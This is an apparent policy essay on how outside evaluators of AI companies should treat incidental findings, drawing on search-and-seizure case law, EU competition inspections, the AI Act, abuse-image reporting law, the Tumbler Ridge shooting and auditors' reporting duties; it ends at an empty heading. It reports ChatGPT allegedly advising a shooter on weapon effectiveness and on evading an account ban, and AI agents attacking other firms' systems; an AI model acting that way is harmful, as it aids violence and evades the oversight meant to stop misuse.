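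An older case, *United States v. Carey*, set a different rule. An officer looking for evidence of drug dealing opened an image of child pornography, then searched for more and found 243. The court let prosecutors use only the first image. The Harvard note objects that this rule makes the outcome depend on what the officer intended, which may be impossible to establish. An evaluator's intentions are easier to check if the company logs the evaluator's searches, so the distinction would work well in an evaluation contract. An evaluator who came across the revenue entry by chance could report it, but would need permission before searching the company's files for more.

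Kozinski's version also allowed more exceptions than its critics suggested. The people sorting the data could tell investigators about information the warrant didn't cover if the court approved, and the government could apply for a new warrant. (EU competition law also lets officials open a new inquiry because of something they found by chance.) The same approach is right for evaluators. Whoever sorts the files should be able to take evidence of a serious crime to an arbitrator, who could release it to the evaluator or to the authorities.

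### Names in the newspaper

In 2009, while the case was still in the courts, the *New York Times* reported that some of baseball's biggest stars had tested positive in 2003, naming Alex Rodriguez in February, Sammy Sosa in June, and David Ortiz and Manny Ramirez in July. Years earlier, the trial judges had ordered the government to return the players' records. In the 2010 opinion, the court treated the stories as harm that the seizure appeared to have caused, but did not say who leaked the names.

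The players won in court, but the ruling could not undo the harm from what the public had already read. A player whose positive result came from a legal supplement was no better off than the others. The court also worried that the union would find it harder to persuade players to take voluntary tests in future. Employees who speak to an evaluator in confidence would likewise be less willing to do so again if their names came out.

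The league needed only a percentage. If somebody had destroyed the names after the count, the agents would have had no list to copy. Evaluators also often need only a count, such as how many users asked a model for help with a crime, and should avoid collecting names to get it.

### How a filter team works

Specialists in the baseball case were supposed to sort the files by relevance. The Justice Department more often uses separate staff, which it calls a filter team or taint team, to screen out lawyers' confidential messages. Courts did little to police these teams until recently, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2022).

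The leading case began in Baltimore. Federal agents suspected a lawyer of obstructing their investigation of his client, who was himself a lawyer and was suspected of laundering money for drug dealers. King (2019), in *In re Search Warrant Issued June 13, 2019*, describes how they searched the first lawyer's firm. A magistrate judge had approved a filter team in advance, without hearing from the firm. It consisted of prosecutors and support staff from the US Attorney's office in Greenbelt, Maryland, along with tax and drug agents and computer examiners. The prosecutors on the case worked in the Baltimore office, and nobody belonged to both teams. The procedure was as follows:

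1. The filter team separates material that is or may be privileged from material that is not, and can send the latter straight to the prosecutors.
2. It checks which of the privileged or possibly privileged items the warrant covers.
3. It divides those items into ones that are wholly privileged, ones that it could release after redaction, and ones where an exception might apply, such as the one for crime and fraud.
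4. It shows the second and third groups to the lawyer's own counsel and tries to agree on what the prosecutors may see.
5. A judge settles any disagreement.

The team could also contact the firm's clients directly and ask them to waive their privilege.

The agents took about 52,000 of the lawyer's emails. The firm found that only 116 were to or from the client or mentioned the client's surname. Many of the rest concerned other clients, some of whom the same US Attorney's office was investigating or prosecuting. The firm had asked the agents to copy only emails that matched relevant search terms, but the agents refused.

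The federal appeals court for the region stopped the filter team and gave the job to the magistrate judge. King held that deciding what is privileged is a judge's task, which a court cannot hand to prosecutors, let alone to tax agents. The first step was the worst, because if the filter team wrongly decided that an email was not privileged, the prosecutors would have it before anyone could object. (The trial court had already changed this step during the appeal.) King also objected that the arrangement relied on the government to protect the law firm's documents from its own prosecutors, and criticised the magistrate judge for approving the team before anyone knew what the agents would seize. Another filter team in Maryland had recently mistakenly given prosecutors thousands of potentially privileged documents.

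The same argument came up again in 2026. In January the FBI searched the home of *Washington Post* reporter Hannah Natanson for material from a contractor accused of unlawfully keeping defence secrets. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In the Matter of the Search of the Real Property and Premises* (2026) reports that she had almost 1,200 confidential sources across more than 120 federal agencies, and that she said they went silent after the search. Kunzelman's *Judge bars government from wholesale search of Washington Post reporter's seized devices* (2026) reports that Magistrate Judge William Porter decided to search her devices himself instead of letting a filter team do it. Judge Anthony Trenga, who had made Capital One hand over its breach report, upheld the decision in May, according to Media Confidential's *Second Judge Blocks DOJ From Examining WaPo Reporter's Devices* (2026).

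The government's best argument in that dispute was that judges may lack the knowledge to sort the files. The Justice Department's *Reply in Support of Objections to Magistrate Judge's Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) accepted that judges can rule on privilege, but said that deciding which files a warrant covers is police work. A judge might not recognise an unmarked extract from a classified document, and could return it to the reporter by mistake. Kagan had made a similar point in 2009, when an FBI examiner thought he would need many months to learn a national security case before he could sort the files. She also argued that a filter team does little for privacy, because somebody still has to read everything. This is only partly true, since the baseball players would have been much better off if the only person to see their results had been a technician forbidden to pass them on.

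### Copies kept for years

Investigators may want to keep a file even if they find nothing useful in it. In November 2003, Army investigators with a warrant copied three hard drives belonging to Stavros Ganias, an accountant whose clients included two companies they were investigating. The copies also contained his personal files. By late 2004, examiners had put the files covered by the warrant on separate media, according to Midpage's case summary, *United States v. Ganias*. The government kept the rest, although investigators had promised to purge it, according to Midpage's summary of an earlier ruling. Investigators later suspected Ganias himself of tax evasion. In 2006 they got a new warrant and searched the old copies again, and a jury later convicted him.

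Three appeals judges ruled in 2014 that keeping the files for so long and then searching them again had violated the Fourth Amendment. The full court reversed the result two years later. In *United States v. Ganias*, Livingston and Lynch (2016) wrote for a large majority that upheld the conviction. Because the majority found that the investigators had acted in good faith, it did not decide whether keeping the files was lawful (Mondaq, 2016). Denny Chin, the only dissenter, would have held that it was unlawful, and he rejected the good-faith excuse (Second Circuit, *United States v. Ganias*, 2016). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, leaving the question open.

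Keeping a complete copy lets others check that nobody has altered the evidence. Without one, Wijk and colleagues could no longer check some of the anecdotes in their report on OpenAI after they left the building. But a copy kept for checking old findings can also be used to answer new questions. METR openly reused Anthropic's material in a second review, apparently without harm, but a later team might be less careful, or a court might demand the files.

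A neutral escrow holder could keep the full copy sealed. The evaluator could open it to defend its published findings, but would need the company's agreement or an arbitrator's approval to search it for anything else. The contract should also set a date for destroying the copy, so that the company isn't relying only on a promise, as Ganias was.

### What applies to a private evaluator

METR and Apollo Research need no warrant when a company invites them in, because the Fourth Amendment restrains only the government. Their rights come from a contract, and the plain view doctrine doesn't entitle them to keep a document they happened to see. The rulings on police searches don't forbid them to report it, though their contract might. If an evaluator takes evidence of a crime to the police on its own initiative, the police can generally use it, because no official carried out the search. This can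 change if officials asked the evaluator to look. The amendment does bind a US government institute that tests models, but a company's consent can replace a warrant, within the limits the company sets.

The baseball players' main remedy was a rule of criminal procedure, which they used to make the government return what it had taken. A company cannot use that rule against a private evaluator. It would have to sue for breach of contract, so the contract has to require the evaluator to return or destroy data.

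Kozinski's rules are still a useful guide to what such a contract should include, but the one about search methods needs changing. It would have barred METR's investigators from asking an AI agent to look through OpenAI's transcripts for anything interesting. That is too strict for evaluators, who are often looking for dangers nobody has thought of. They should be free to run open-ended searches for strange behaviour by models, but not open-ended searches of what employees and users have written.

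Government investigators who filter the files they seize may see too much, while an AI company that filters its own files before an evaluator reads them may remove too much. An independent filter would be fairer but expensive. The Justice Department has paid outsiders hundreds of thousands of dollars to separate privileged files in some cases. OpenAI could easily afford that, but a small nonprofit could not. The company should therefore pay for the filter through an intermediary that chooses it.

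An outsider who doesn't understand AI might also remove the wrong things. For example, Anthropic accidentally rewarded its model's written reasoning, and most lawyers would have seen that as a confidential training detail. The outsider should remove only what a non-expert can recognise, such as medical records and lawyers' advice, and leave the technical material for the evaluator.

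## EU inspections: what officials may do with documents they did not seek

American judges disagreed about whether investigators who come across evidence of an unrelated crime should have to ignore it. In EU competition cases, the rule has been fairly settled since 1989. Officials may not use a document they did not seek as evidence, but they may open a new inquiry because of it. The EU recently gained powers to examine AI models too, and the rules on those powers are much less clear.

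The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces competition law against cartels, in which rivals secretly agree on prices, and against companies that abuse a dominant position. Its officials can make unannounced visits to a company's offices to look for evidence. Lawyers call these visits dawn raids.

### Dow Benelux and the plastics cartels

In October 1983 Commission officials inspected several companies that they suspected of running a cartel in polypropylene, a plastic. What they found made them suspect agreements on two other plastics, PVC and polyethylene. In January 1987 the Commission inspected Dow's Dutch company over those two plastics, relying on information from the other companies' files. Dow learned the source of this information only after sending the court its written arguments. It complained that the Commission had gathered the information for one purpose and used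 it for another.

In *Dow Benelux NV v Commission of the European Communities* (1989), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, agreed with Dow that the Commission must state the subject and purpose of an inspection and may not use what it gathers for anything else. Otherwise the Commission could rely on evidence unrelated to the suspicion it had disclosed to the company, and the company could not defend itself properly. But the court ruled against Dow, holding that the Commission could still open an inquiry to check information that it "happened to obtain".

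This distinction gives the company some protection, even though the Commission can act on the document either way. In a 2002 ruling on the PVC cartel, the court confirmed that the Commission may ask for the same document again in a new case and then use it as evidence. To do so, the Commission has to name its new suspicion in a decision that the company can challenge.

The rule protects a company less when the Commission describes the inspection broadly, because fewer documents then fall outside its scope. Dow also objected that the decision was vague. It covered agreements on plastics "including, but not limited to" one type of polyethylene. The court thought the Commission could have been more precise, but let the decision stand. The Commission writes this description itself, whereas OpenAI strongly influenced the scope of METR's investigation.

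### Why a briefing spoiled the Deutsche Bahn inspection

In March 2011 the Commission inspected the German railway company Deutsche Bahn, which it suspected of giving its own subsidiaries preferential rebates on electricity for trains. Steptoe's *The fine line between fortuitous discovery and fishing expedition* describes how the Commission, while briefing its inspectors, also told them about an unrelated complaint concerning DUSS, a subsidiary that runs freight terminals.

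The inspectors found documents about DUSS. According to Noerr's *Dawn Raids*, the first inspection ran from March 29 to 31, and the Commission adopted a second decision, covering DUSS, on March 30. It adopted a third in July. The General Court, which hears such cases first, upheld all three decisions in 2013.

Nils Wahl, an Advocate General who advised the Court of Justice on the appeal, disagreed. He accepted that the Commission need not "turn a blind eye" to evidence it finds "purely by coincidence" (quoted in Kluwer Competition Law Blog, *European Commission dawn raids*, 2015). The Commission said it had mentioned the DUSS complaint as background, but Wahl suspected that it wanted its staff to "keep their eyes peeled" (quoted in Chilling Competition, 2015).

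The Court of Justice sided with Wahl in June 2015. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Dawn raids*, it held that the complaint was not general background because it was unrelated to the subject of the inspection. Mondaq's *ECJ largely confirms EU Commission's dawn raid powers* explains that the inspection was irregular because the inspectors already knew of the complaint when they seized documents outside the inspection's scope. The court annulled the second and third decisions but let the first stand, and rejected Deutsche Bahn's argument that the Commission should have got a judge's permission beforehand.

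The briefing mattered because it changed what the inspectors were likely to notice. An inspector skimming thousands of pages for electricity prices would probably pass over a dispute about freight terminals unless a colleague had mentioned one. The Commission cannot rely on *Dow Benelux* if it primed its inspectors, whereas American police can rely on plain view even if they expected to find the item. Priming is difficult to prove, and Deutsche Bahn was lucky that the Commission admitted the briefing and disputed only its purpose.

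Evaluators who work with several AI companies arrive with suspicions too. If METR has seen one company mistakenly reward its model's written reasoning, it will want to check for the same error at the next. It should add that check to the agreed questions before it starts, so that nobody can accuse it of passing off a deliberate search as an accidental finding.

### Price fixing in an agent's log

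The two judgments, with the 2002 ruling, give a rule in five steps:

1. The Commission states what it suspects and what it is looking for.
2. Inspectors may search wherever such evidence is likely to be, including in files they could not have named in advance.
3. If they come across evidence of something else, they may not use it against the company directly.
4. The Commission may open a new inquiry because of it, and obtain the document again under a new decision.
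5. Steps 3 and 4 apply only to real accidents. If someone told the inspectors to look out for the other matter, a court can annul the new decision.

Suppose officials are examining a model made by a company, Alder, whose agents have broken into other firms' systems. In the logs they find an email that an agent drafted for a sales manager. It confirms to a rival, Birch, that both companies will raise prices by 15% in March.

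The email is unrelated to the break-ins, so the officials could not use it to punish Alder. Under the competition rule, though, the Commission could open a cartel inquiry and demand the email again. It could also inspect Birch, which was not part of the first inspection, just as it inspected Dow because of other companies' papers.

If a colleague had remarked before the visit that AI companies' prices looked suspiciously similar, the find would resemble the DUSS documents, and a court would probably annul whatever followed. Searching the logs for the word "price" would raise the same problem even without a briefing, unless prices had something to do with the break-ins. An official who asked an AI agent to report anything interesting would also be in a weak position, because it is hard to call a discovery a coincidence after such a broad instruction, even if nobody told the agent to look for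 cartels.

### Lawyers' letters and sealed envelopes

EU competition law protects fewer communications with lawyers than American law does. The Court of Justice set the test in *AM & S* (1982), after a British zinc producer refused to show inspectors some of its legal papers. The client must have made the communication for its defence, and the lawyer must be independent and entitled to practise in a member state. The competition regulation of the time did not mention privilege, so the court derived the protection from principles common to the member states' laws.

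In 2003 officials inspected the chemical company Akzo Nobel and its subsidiary Akcros in Britain. The disputed papers included two emails between Akcros's general manager and an in-house lawyer at Akzo who belonged to the Dutch bar. The Court of Justice ruled in 2010 that the emails were not protected. It reasoned that a lawyer who depends on the client for a salary is less independent than an outside lawyer, however strict the bar's rules.

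The lack of protection for in-house lawyers' advice is hard on honest lawyers, but it removes most of the benefit of adding an in-house lawyer to a message channel, as OpenAI did with "excise-libgen". Advice to an American company from a Californian law firm is also unprotected unless the lawyer is entitled to practise in the EU, so the Commission might get a memo that a New York judge would withhold from the newspapers. A company in that position should hand over the memo only under compulsion and object in writing, because American courts are less likely to find that it waived privilege if the disclosure was involuntary.

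When the company and the inspectors disagree about a document, they can use a sealed envelope. The General Court set out the procedure in 2007, at an earlier stage of the Akzo case:

1. The company explains why the document is privileged, for example by naming its author and recipient, without revealing its contents.
2. The officials may glance at the heading and layout, unless even a glance would give the contents away.
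3. If they are still not convinced, they seal a copy in an envelope and take it with them.
4. If the Commission rejects the claim, it issues a decision, which the company can challenge in court.
5. The Commission may not open the envelope until the deadline for a challenge has passed. A company that sues can ask the court to keep it closed for longer.

The court found that the officials had not treated Akzo's papers this way, but Akzo lost anyway because the papers were not privileged.

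AI evaluators could easily copy the procedure. The company would encrypt a disputed thread and give the key to an arbitrator, and the evaluator would keep the encrypted file so that the company couldn't alter or delete it. Unlike a filter team, this costs almost nothing until somebody objects. But it works only if the company spots the thread before the evaluator reads it.

### What the AI Act lets the Commission see

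The European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Under Article 91, it can request documents and any other information it needs to judge whether a company is complying. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the company's model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole EU. Every request must state its purpose. Neither article lets officials search an office unannounced, so a company has more time to remove sensitive files than Deutsche Bahn had.

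The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) still lets the Commission ask for access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it, at any level of access that the company's employees have. These rules have applied since August 10, according to the *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). But they concern access to a model, so a company could reasonably argue that they do not cover its internal messages.

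The Commission may also order the company to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. METR had no such protection at OpenAI. But the logs are the best evidence of whether a discovery was accidental, and without them Alder could not show that an official had searched for "price". The Commission should therefore keep its own record of its searches and give it to a court if a company alleges a fishing expedition.

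### Who can be an expert

The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, through public procurement or from its scientific panel, a group of independent AI specialists. The experts must be competent and independent of AI companies. To judge independence, the Commission looks at shared owners, managers, staff and resources, at previous appointments, and at contracts with any AI company over at least the past 12 months.

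METR, Apollo Research and Transluce would have to declare their agreements with OpenAI. The rules only require the Commission to take such contracts into account. This is sensible, because excluding everyone with a recent contract would exclude most people who have done this work. The company can object to an expert but has no veto.

Article 339 of the EU's founding treaty requires experts to keep what they learn confidential, even after their appointment ends. The rules give them no right to publish their findings, so an expert working for the Commission has less freedom to publish than METR had at OpenAI.

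The Commission has more power than METR over what a company can keep secret. In proceedings that may lead to a fine, it can require the company to justify each claim of confidentiality and describe each redaction. It may disregard unsupported claims, and it can disclose confidential material if there is an overriding interest in disclosing it. The company gets at least a week's warning before any disclosure. These rules would be a good model for evaluators' contracts, with an arbitrator in the Commission's place.

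### What the Act provides for chance finds

Neither the two articles nor the implementing rules cover what an inspector should do with Alder's email. Competition law expressly limits the use of information to the purpose for which the Commission gathered it. The closest provision in these parts of the AI Act is Article 78, on confidentiality, under which authorities may request only "strictly necessary" data and must delete it once they no longer need it for the original purpose.

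In *Dow Benelux* the court relied on both the express limit and the duty to state a purpose. The AI Act contains only the duty to state a purpose, but a court would probably still apply the same rule, because the company's right to defend itself matters just as much in an AI case. It would probably recognise privilege too, since the Act doesn't mention privilege but neither did the regulation in *AM & S*.

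The duty to delete causes a problem here, because officials who promptly deleted everything unrelated to the break-ins would delete the email before anyone could decide whether to open a cartel inquiry. They could instead seal the email, tell the Commission's cartel investigators only that it exists and what it concerns, and delete it if the investigators do not ask for it by a fixed date.

The 2024 version of the Act required market surveillance authorities, which check AI products in each country, to report every year anything they had come across that might interest competition authorities. Lawmakers evidently did not object to such reports in principle, but they did not include the same duty in the articles on evaluating general-purpose models.

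Confidentiality under Article 78 also has exceptions. It does not protect trade secrets in the cases listed in Article 5 of the EU's trade secrets directive, which include revealing wrongdoing to protect the public interest. Authorities may still warn one another, and anyone required to give information under national criminal law must still do so. The Commission and member states may also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it. An expert who wanted to go to the press would still have to consider Article 339, which has no express exception for revealing wrongdoing.

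Older competition cases suggest how courts might treat information that passes from one authority to another. In a 1992 case about Spanish banks, the Court of Justice held that national authorities could not use unpublished answers that companies had given the Commission as evidence, according to the headnote on Lexploria. But the authorities did not have to forget what they had learned, or suffer "acute amnesia", and could open their own inquiry. Later rules let competition authorities share evidence more freely.

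Other authorities can also pass information to the Commission. Italian tax inspectors found evidence of a cartel while searching the home and office of a Pacific Fruit employee, and Mondaq's *Commission can use cartel intel from agencies* reports that the Commission was allowed to use it. The court treated whether the tax inspectors could pass the evidence on as a question of Italian law. An AI company should therefore assume that an email found by one authority may reach another.

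### When an inspector meets personal data

The AI Act leaves EU data-protection law in force, in a clause reproduced by AGORA. The Commission must follow Regulation 2018/1725, while national authorities and private evaluators in the EU come under the General Data Protection Regulation, which imposes much the same duties. Reading a chat counts as processing it, so these duties apply even if an inspector opens it by mistake. The inspector's organisation must

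- have a legal basis, which for the Commission is usually its public task, and a further justification for sensitive data such as medical records
- collect no more personal data than it needs, and delete it when the need ends
- not reuse it for an incompatible purpose
- tell the people concerned, unless this is impossible, would take disproportionate effort or would seriously harm the inspection
- keep it secure, report most breaches to the data-protection supervisor within 72 hours, and warn the people affected if the risk to them is high.

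The protective order in the case authors brought against OpenAI contained no such duty to warn users. The duty to tell people about the inspection itself is weaker than it looks, because an inspector who samples a million chats with the names removed can fairly say that tracing every user would take disproportionate effort and further invade their privacy.

None of these duties requires an inspector to report the company for holding the data. An official who finds medical records in a training set must handle them carefully, but the patients may never learn that the company had them. The AI Office should report such a find to the data-protection authority, which needs only a description of the records and their location, not another copy.

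### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than thirty companies. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* lists their subjects as cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

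In September a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could evaluate models and, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall" them (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks on other firms. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act reaches that far. One likely difficulty is that it applies to companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), while the models that attacked Hugging Face were largely internal.

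By late November the Commission had sent both companies further questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). An open letter from several civil society groups urged EU leaders to ensure that the Act is fully enforced and that the requests are followed by steps ranging from evaluations to fines. The Commission does not appear to have begun an evaluation under Article 92 by early December.

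So far, companies have mostly chosen which documents to send, and officials have had few opportunities to find anything by accident. That may change if the AI Office adopts embedded evaluation, the subject of a workshop it plans for January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* includes questions about what access embedded evaluators should have, how they could widen their scope during an evaluation, and when a company may redact or delay a report. It includes none about what evaluators should do with evidence of something they were not sent to investigate.

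## Illegal images, threats and corporate crime: findings that must be reported

An evaluator can usually promise to keep a training recipe secret without harming anyone, but secrecy is much harder to defend if the evaluator finds images of child abuse, a user who talks about shooting people, or managers who deceive investors. The law requires some people to report these findings, but rarely an outside evaluator of an AI company. The evaluator may still be free to report them, and it can commit a crime by keeping abuse images as evidence.

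### Abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION, a German nonprofit, published LAION-5B, a list of links to more than 5.85 billion captioned pictures on the public web. LAION (2023) stresses that the list contains no pictures. Developers who want to train an image generator on it have to download the pictures themselves. Fortune (2023) reports that Google kept its Imagen model from the public in 2022 after an audit of a LAION dataset found pornography and racist slurs.

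In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory checked whether any of the links led to child abuse images. He could not simply look, because American law has no exemption for researchers who download such pictures. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, worked around this as follows ("CSAM" stands for child sexual abuse material):

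1. LAION's software had already scored the pictures for how likely they were to be explicit, so Thiel started with links that had very high scores.
2. He had PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service, check the pictures behind those links. It reduces a picture to a numerical fingerprint, which survives resizing and small edits, and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images.
3. He searched the dataset for pictures that resembled the matches, which produced candidates that were on nobody's list.
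4. Outside child-protection specialists, who can lawfully view such material, confirmed what they could.

Thiel found 3,226 suspected entries, and the specialists confirmed 1,008. The true number was probably higher, because PhotoDNA recognises only known pictures and many of the links had stopped working by 2023. A developer who had downloaded the pictures earlier could still have them. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, popular image generators had trained directly on this material.

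LAION withdrew the dataset at once. Eight months later it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing links that appeared on lists from the child-protection organisations Internet Watch Foundation, in Britain, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. The Decoder reports that LAION removed 2,236 links, including Stanford's 1,008, and that many were probably already dead.

Publishing a cleaned list creates a risk, because anyone who kept the old list could compare it with the new one and look for abuse images among the missing links. But the illegal links are hard to pick out, because hundreds of millions of other links are also missing from Re-LAION-5B, which has about 5.5 billion entries. People who have the old dataset can still clean it by deleting everything that is missing from the new list.

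Nobody can make them do it, though, and cleaning a dataset doesn't change models already trained on it. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Thiel praised the clean-up but wanted developers to withdraw the "tainted models" as well. The company Runway took down an old version of Stable Diffusion that week.

An AI company could run the same kind of fingerprint check on its training data before letting an evaluator open any of it. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet describes a similar scan that border officers have for phones, which takes about 15 seconds and alerts the officer to a match without showing the picture. Fingerprint checks miss new illegal pictures, so an evaluator may still come across one.

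### What a finder may keep

Evaluators normally keep evidence of what they report, but in the United States knowingly possessing a child sexual abuse image is a federal crime. The defence for people who come across such images is narrow. It covers only those who had fewer than three images, showed them to no one but the police, and promptly and in good faith either destroyed them or reported them to the police and gave the police access. An evaluator could not use this defence after copying a folder of fifty pictures to prove that a company had them, or after emailing a single picture to a colleague for a second opinion.

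Federal law (18 U.S.C. 2258A) requires online service providers that learn of apparent child abuse images to report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children as soon as reasonably possible, and to preserve what they reported for a year. Providers do not have to search for such images. A very large provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 the first time.

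An outside evaluator is not a provider, so this duty doesn't apply to it, though anyone may send the centre a tip. Some states also require computer technicians to report such images, and a court might conceivably count an evaluator as one. The evaluator's best course is to stop, record the file's location and fingerprint, and tell a person named in the contract. The company then keeps the image, as the law requires, and gives the evaluator the number of its report to the centre. If no number arrives within a day or so, the evaluator should send a tip itself.

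The report should also state where the image came from. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that Amazon had made most of the more than one million AI-related reports the centre received in 2025, after scanning its training data. Amazon gave so little information about its sources that the centre could do almost nothing with the reports. An evaluator with access to the training records may be able to identify the source, and a company should not be allowed to withhold this information as a trade secret.

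### Britain's authorised testers

Testing whether a model will produce abuse images is even riskier than coming across them, because the tester creates an abuse image if the safeguards fail. Hanson (2025) wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that companies were "legally blocked" from running such tests, or would "face significant legal risk" if they did.

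Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* is meant to solve this. It lets ministers make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to a list of offences, including making and possessing abuse images. The list also covers extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. Ministers can charge fees, attach conditions to an authorisation and make it an offence to break them. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) names AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation as likely testers, and promises a group of experts to design safeguards against leaks and protect testers' wellbeing.

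This power has been in force since June 29, 2026, but it protects a tester only after ministers make the regulations, Parliament approves them (Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025)), and ministers authorise that tester. Until then, testing carries the same legal risk as it did before the power came into force.

The defence is also poorly suited to accidental discoveries, because it covers work done in connection with testing whether a technology can create illegal material. An evaluator who opens an abuse image in a training set while studying deception is not doing that kind of testing. The evaluator would have to rely on older defences, such as having a legitimate reason for possessing the image, and would not know whether they would succeed until a court decided.

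The same Act makes it an offence to make, adapt or possess a generator of abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. The offence is not yet in force. Once it is, an evaluator who fine-tunes a model to test whether its safeguards against such images can be removed could commit this offence, and should get an authorisation first.

Another part of the Act, also not yet in force, requires certain adults in England to report suspected sexual offences against children. It covers people who work with children or do certain other listed activities, so it almost certainly excludes AI evaluators. But they would benefit from two of its provisions. A report does not breach any duty of confidence, and anyone who tries to stop a required report can go to prison for up to seven years.

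Under one provision, the duty to report pictures begins only when a person "sees an image". This would suit evaluators badly, because the safest way to do this work is to avoid looking, and a fingerprint match that nobody looks at would not count. A rule for evaluators should require a report once a match is confirmed.

### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, most of them at the secondary school. The *Wall Street Journal* reported later that month that in June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems had flagged the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT about gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed what to do, and some wanted to tell the police. OpenAI's leaders decided against it because the chats did not meet the company's threshold of a credible and imminent risk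 of serious physical harm to others. OpenAI banned the account, but the shooter opened a second one, which the company found only after the attack.

More of the conversations became public in September. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) describes an alleged exchange about how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom. ChatGPT also reportedly gave the shooter tips on avoiding another ban (MobileSyrup, *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter*, 2026). *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) quotes one of its replies: "You can still be twisted. Just be clever about it."

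OpenAI changed its rules about two weeks after the shooting. It told the Canadian government that it would now consider going to the police even if a user had not mentioned a target, a method and a time. It said it would have reported the June account under the new rules. It also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who come back.

The Canadian government still thought the September report raised "serious questions" about OpenAI, and the journalist behind it was still waiting for the company's answers (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*). British Columbia's attorney general asked for a change to the Criminal Code so that somebody is accountable for what AI does (The Canadian Press, 2026, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*). OpenAI also faces several lawsuits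 over the shooting.

The old threshold was too strict mainly because of the word "imminent". The attack came about eight months after the ban, so even a perfect forecaster might have said in June that it was not imminent. But a much looser threshold would also harm innocent people. Suppose one user in a million is planning an attack, and reviewers recognise every one of them but wrongly suspect one in a thousand of the rest. They would then report about a thousand innocent people for each attacker. Many of those people would be writing fiction or describing thoughts they would never act on, and some would stop confiding in anyone after a visit from the police.

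### Whether an evaluator would have to warn anyone

If an outside evaluator had been checking OpenAI's safety monitoring in July 2025 and had read the flagged chats, it would probably have had no legal duty to tell anyone. American and Canadian law generally does not require people to warn others of a danger they did not create. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff*, a 1976 case in which California's highest court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person whom their patient threatens. That duty depends on the therapist's relationship with the patient, and an evaluator has no relationship with the users whose chats it reads. A court might still find a duty if the evaluator's contract made it responsible for catching threats.

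The evaluator might also be unable to identify the user, because companies often remove names before they let outsiders read chats. This protects users but leaves the evaluator with nothing useful to tell the police. The company should therefore keep a key that connects each chat with its account, and the contract should require it to have a trained person review any reported threat within hours of receiving the report. If the company does not respond and the evaluator still believes that someone's life is in danger, the contract should let the evaluator call the police. American law already allows providers to give the authorities a user's messages in such an emergency, so a company can't fairly object on privacy grounds.

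An evaluator in July 2025 would also have learned that some employees had wanted to call the police and their leaders had disagreed. It would not have been well placed to overrule that decision on one chat, but it could have sampled the threats that OpenAI had decided not to report and asked an expert in violence how many looked dangerous. This might have shown, before anybody died, that the threshold was wrong, and the evaluator could have published the result without exposing any user.

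### How an auditor reports a crime

Financial auditors have had a detailed procedure for such discoveries since 1995, when Congress added Section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act. The section applies to accounting firms that audit companies under American securities law and covers any illegal act that the auditor "detects or otherwise becomes aware of" during the audit, including by accident.

An auditor who came across the double-counted revenue from the earlier example would go through these steps:

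1. **Assess.** The auditor works out whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred and, if so, how it might affect the accounts, including through fines and damages.
2. **Tell management.** Unless the matter is clearly trivial, the auditor informs the right level of management as soon as practicable, and makes sure that the board's audit committee knows.
3. **Tell the board.** The auditor waits to see what the company does. If the act materially affects the accounts, senior management has not taken timely and appropriate action, and the failure would justify an unusual audit report or the auditor's resignation, the auditor reports its conclusions directly to the full board as soon as practicable.
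4. **The company tells the regulator.** The company has one business day to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and must give the auditor a copy of the notice.
5. **The auditor tells the regulator.** If the copy does not arrive in time, the auditor has one more business day to send its own report to the SEC. It may resign, but it still has to send the report.

If the board received the report on a Monday, the company would have until the end of Tuesday and the auditor until the end of Wednesday. The early steps have no fixed deadline, so an auditor who is slow to reach a conclusion can delay the later ones for a long time.

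Most problems never reach the SEC. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, counted only about 30 of these reports between 1996 and early 2003. Some companies presumably corrected their accounts to avoid being reported. But Enron and WorldCom collapsed during the same years, so some auditors probably also avoided reaching the conclusion that would have forced them to report.

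### What an AI evaluator lacks

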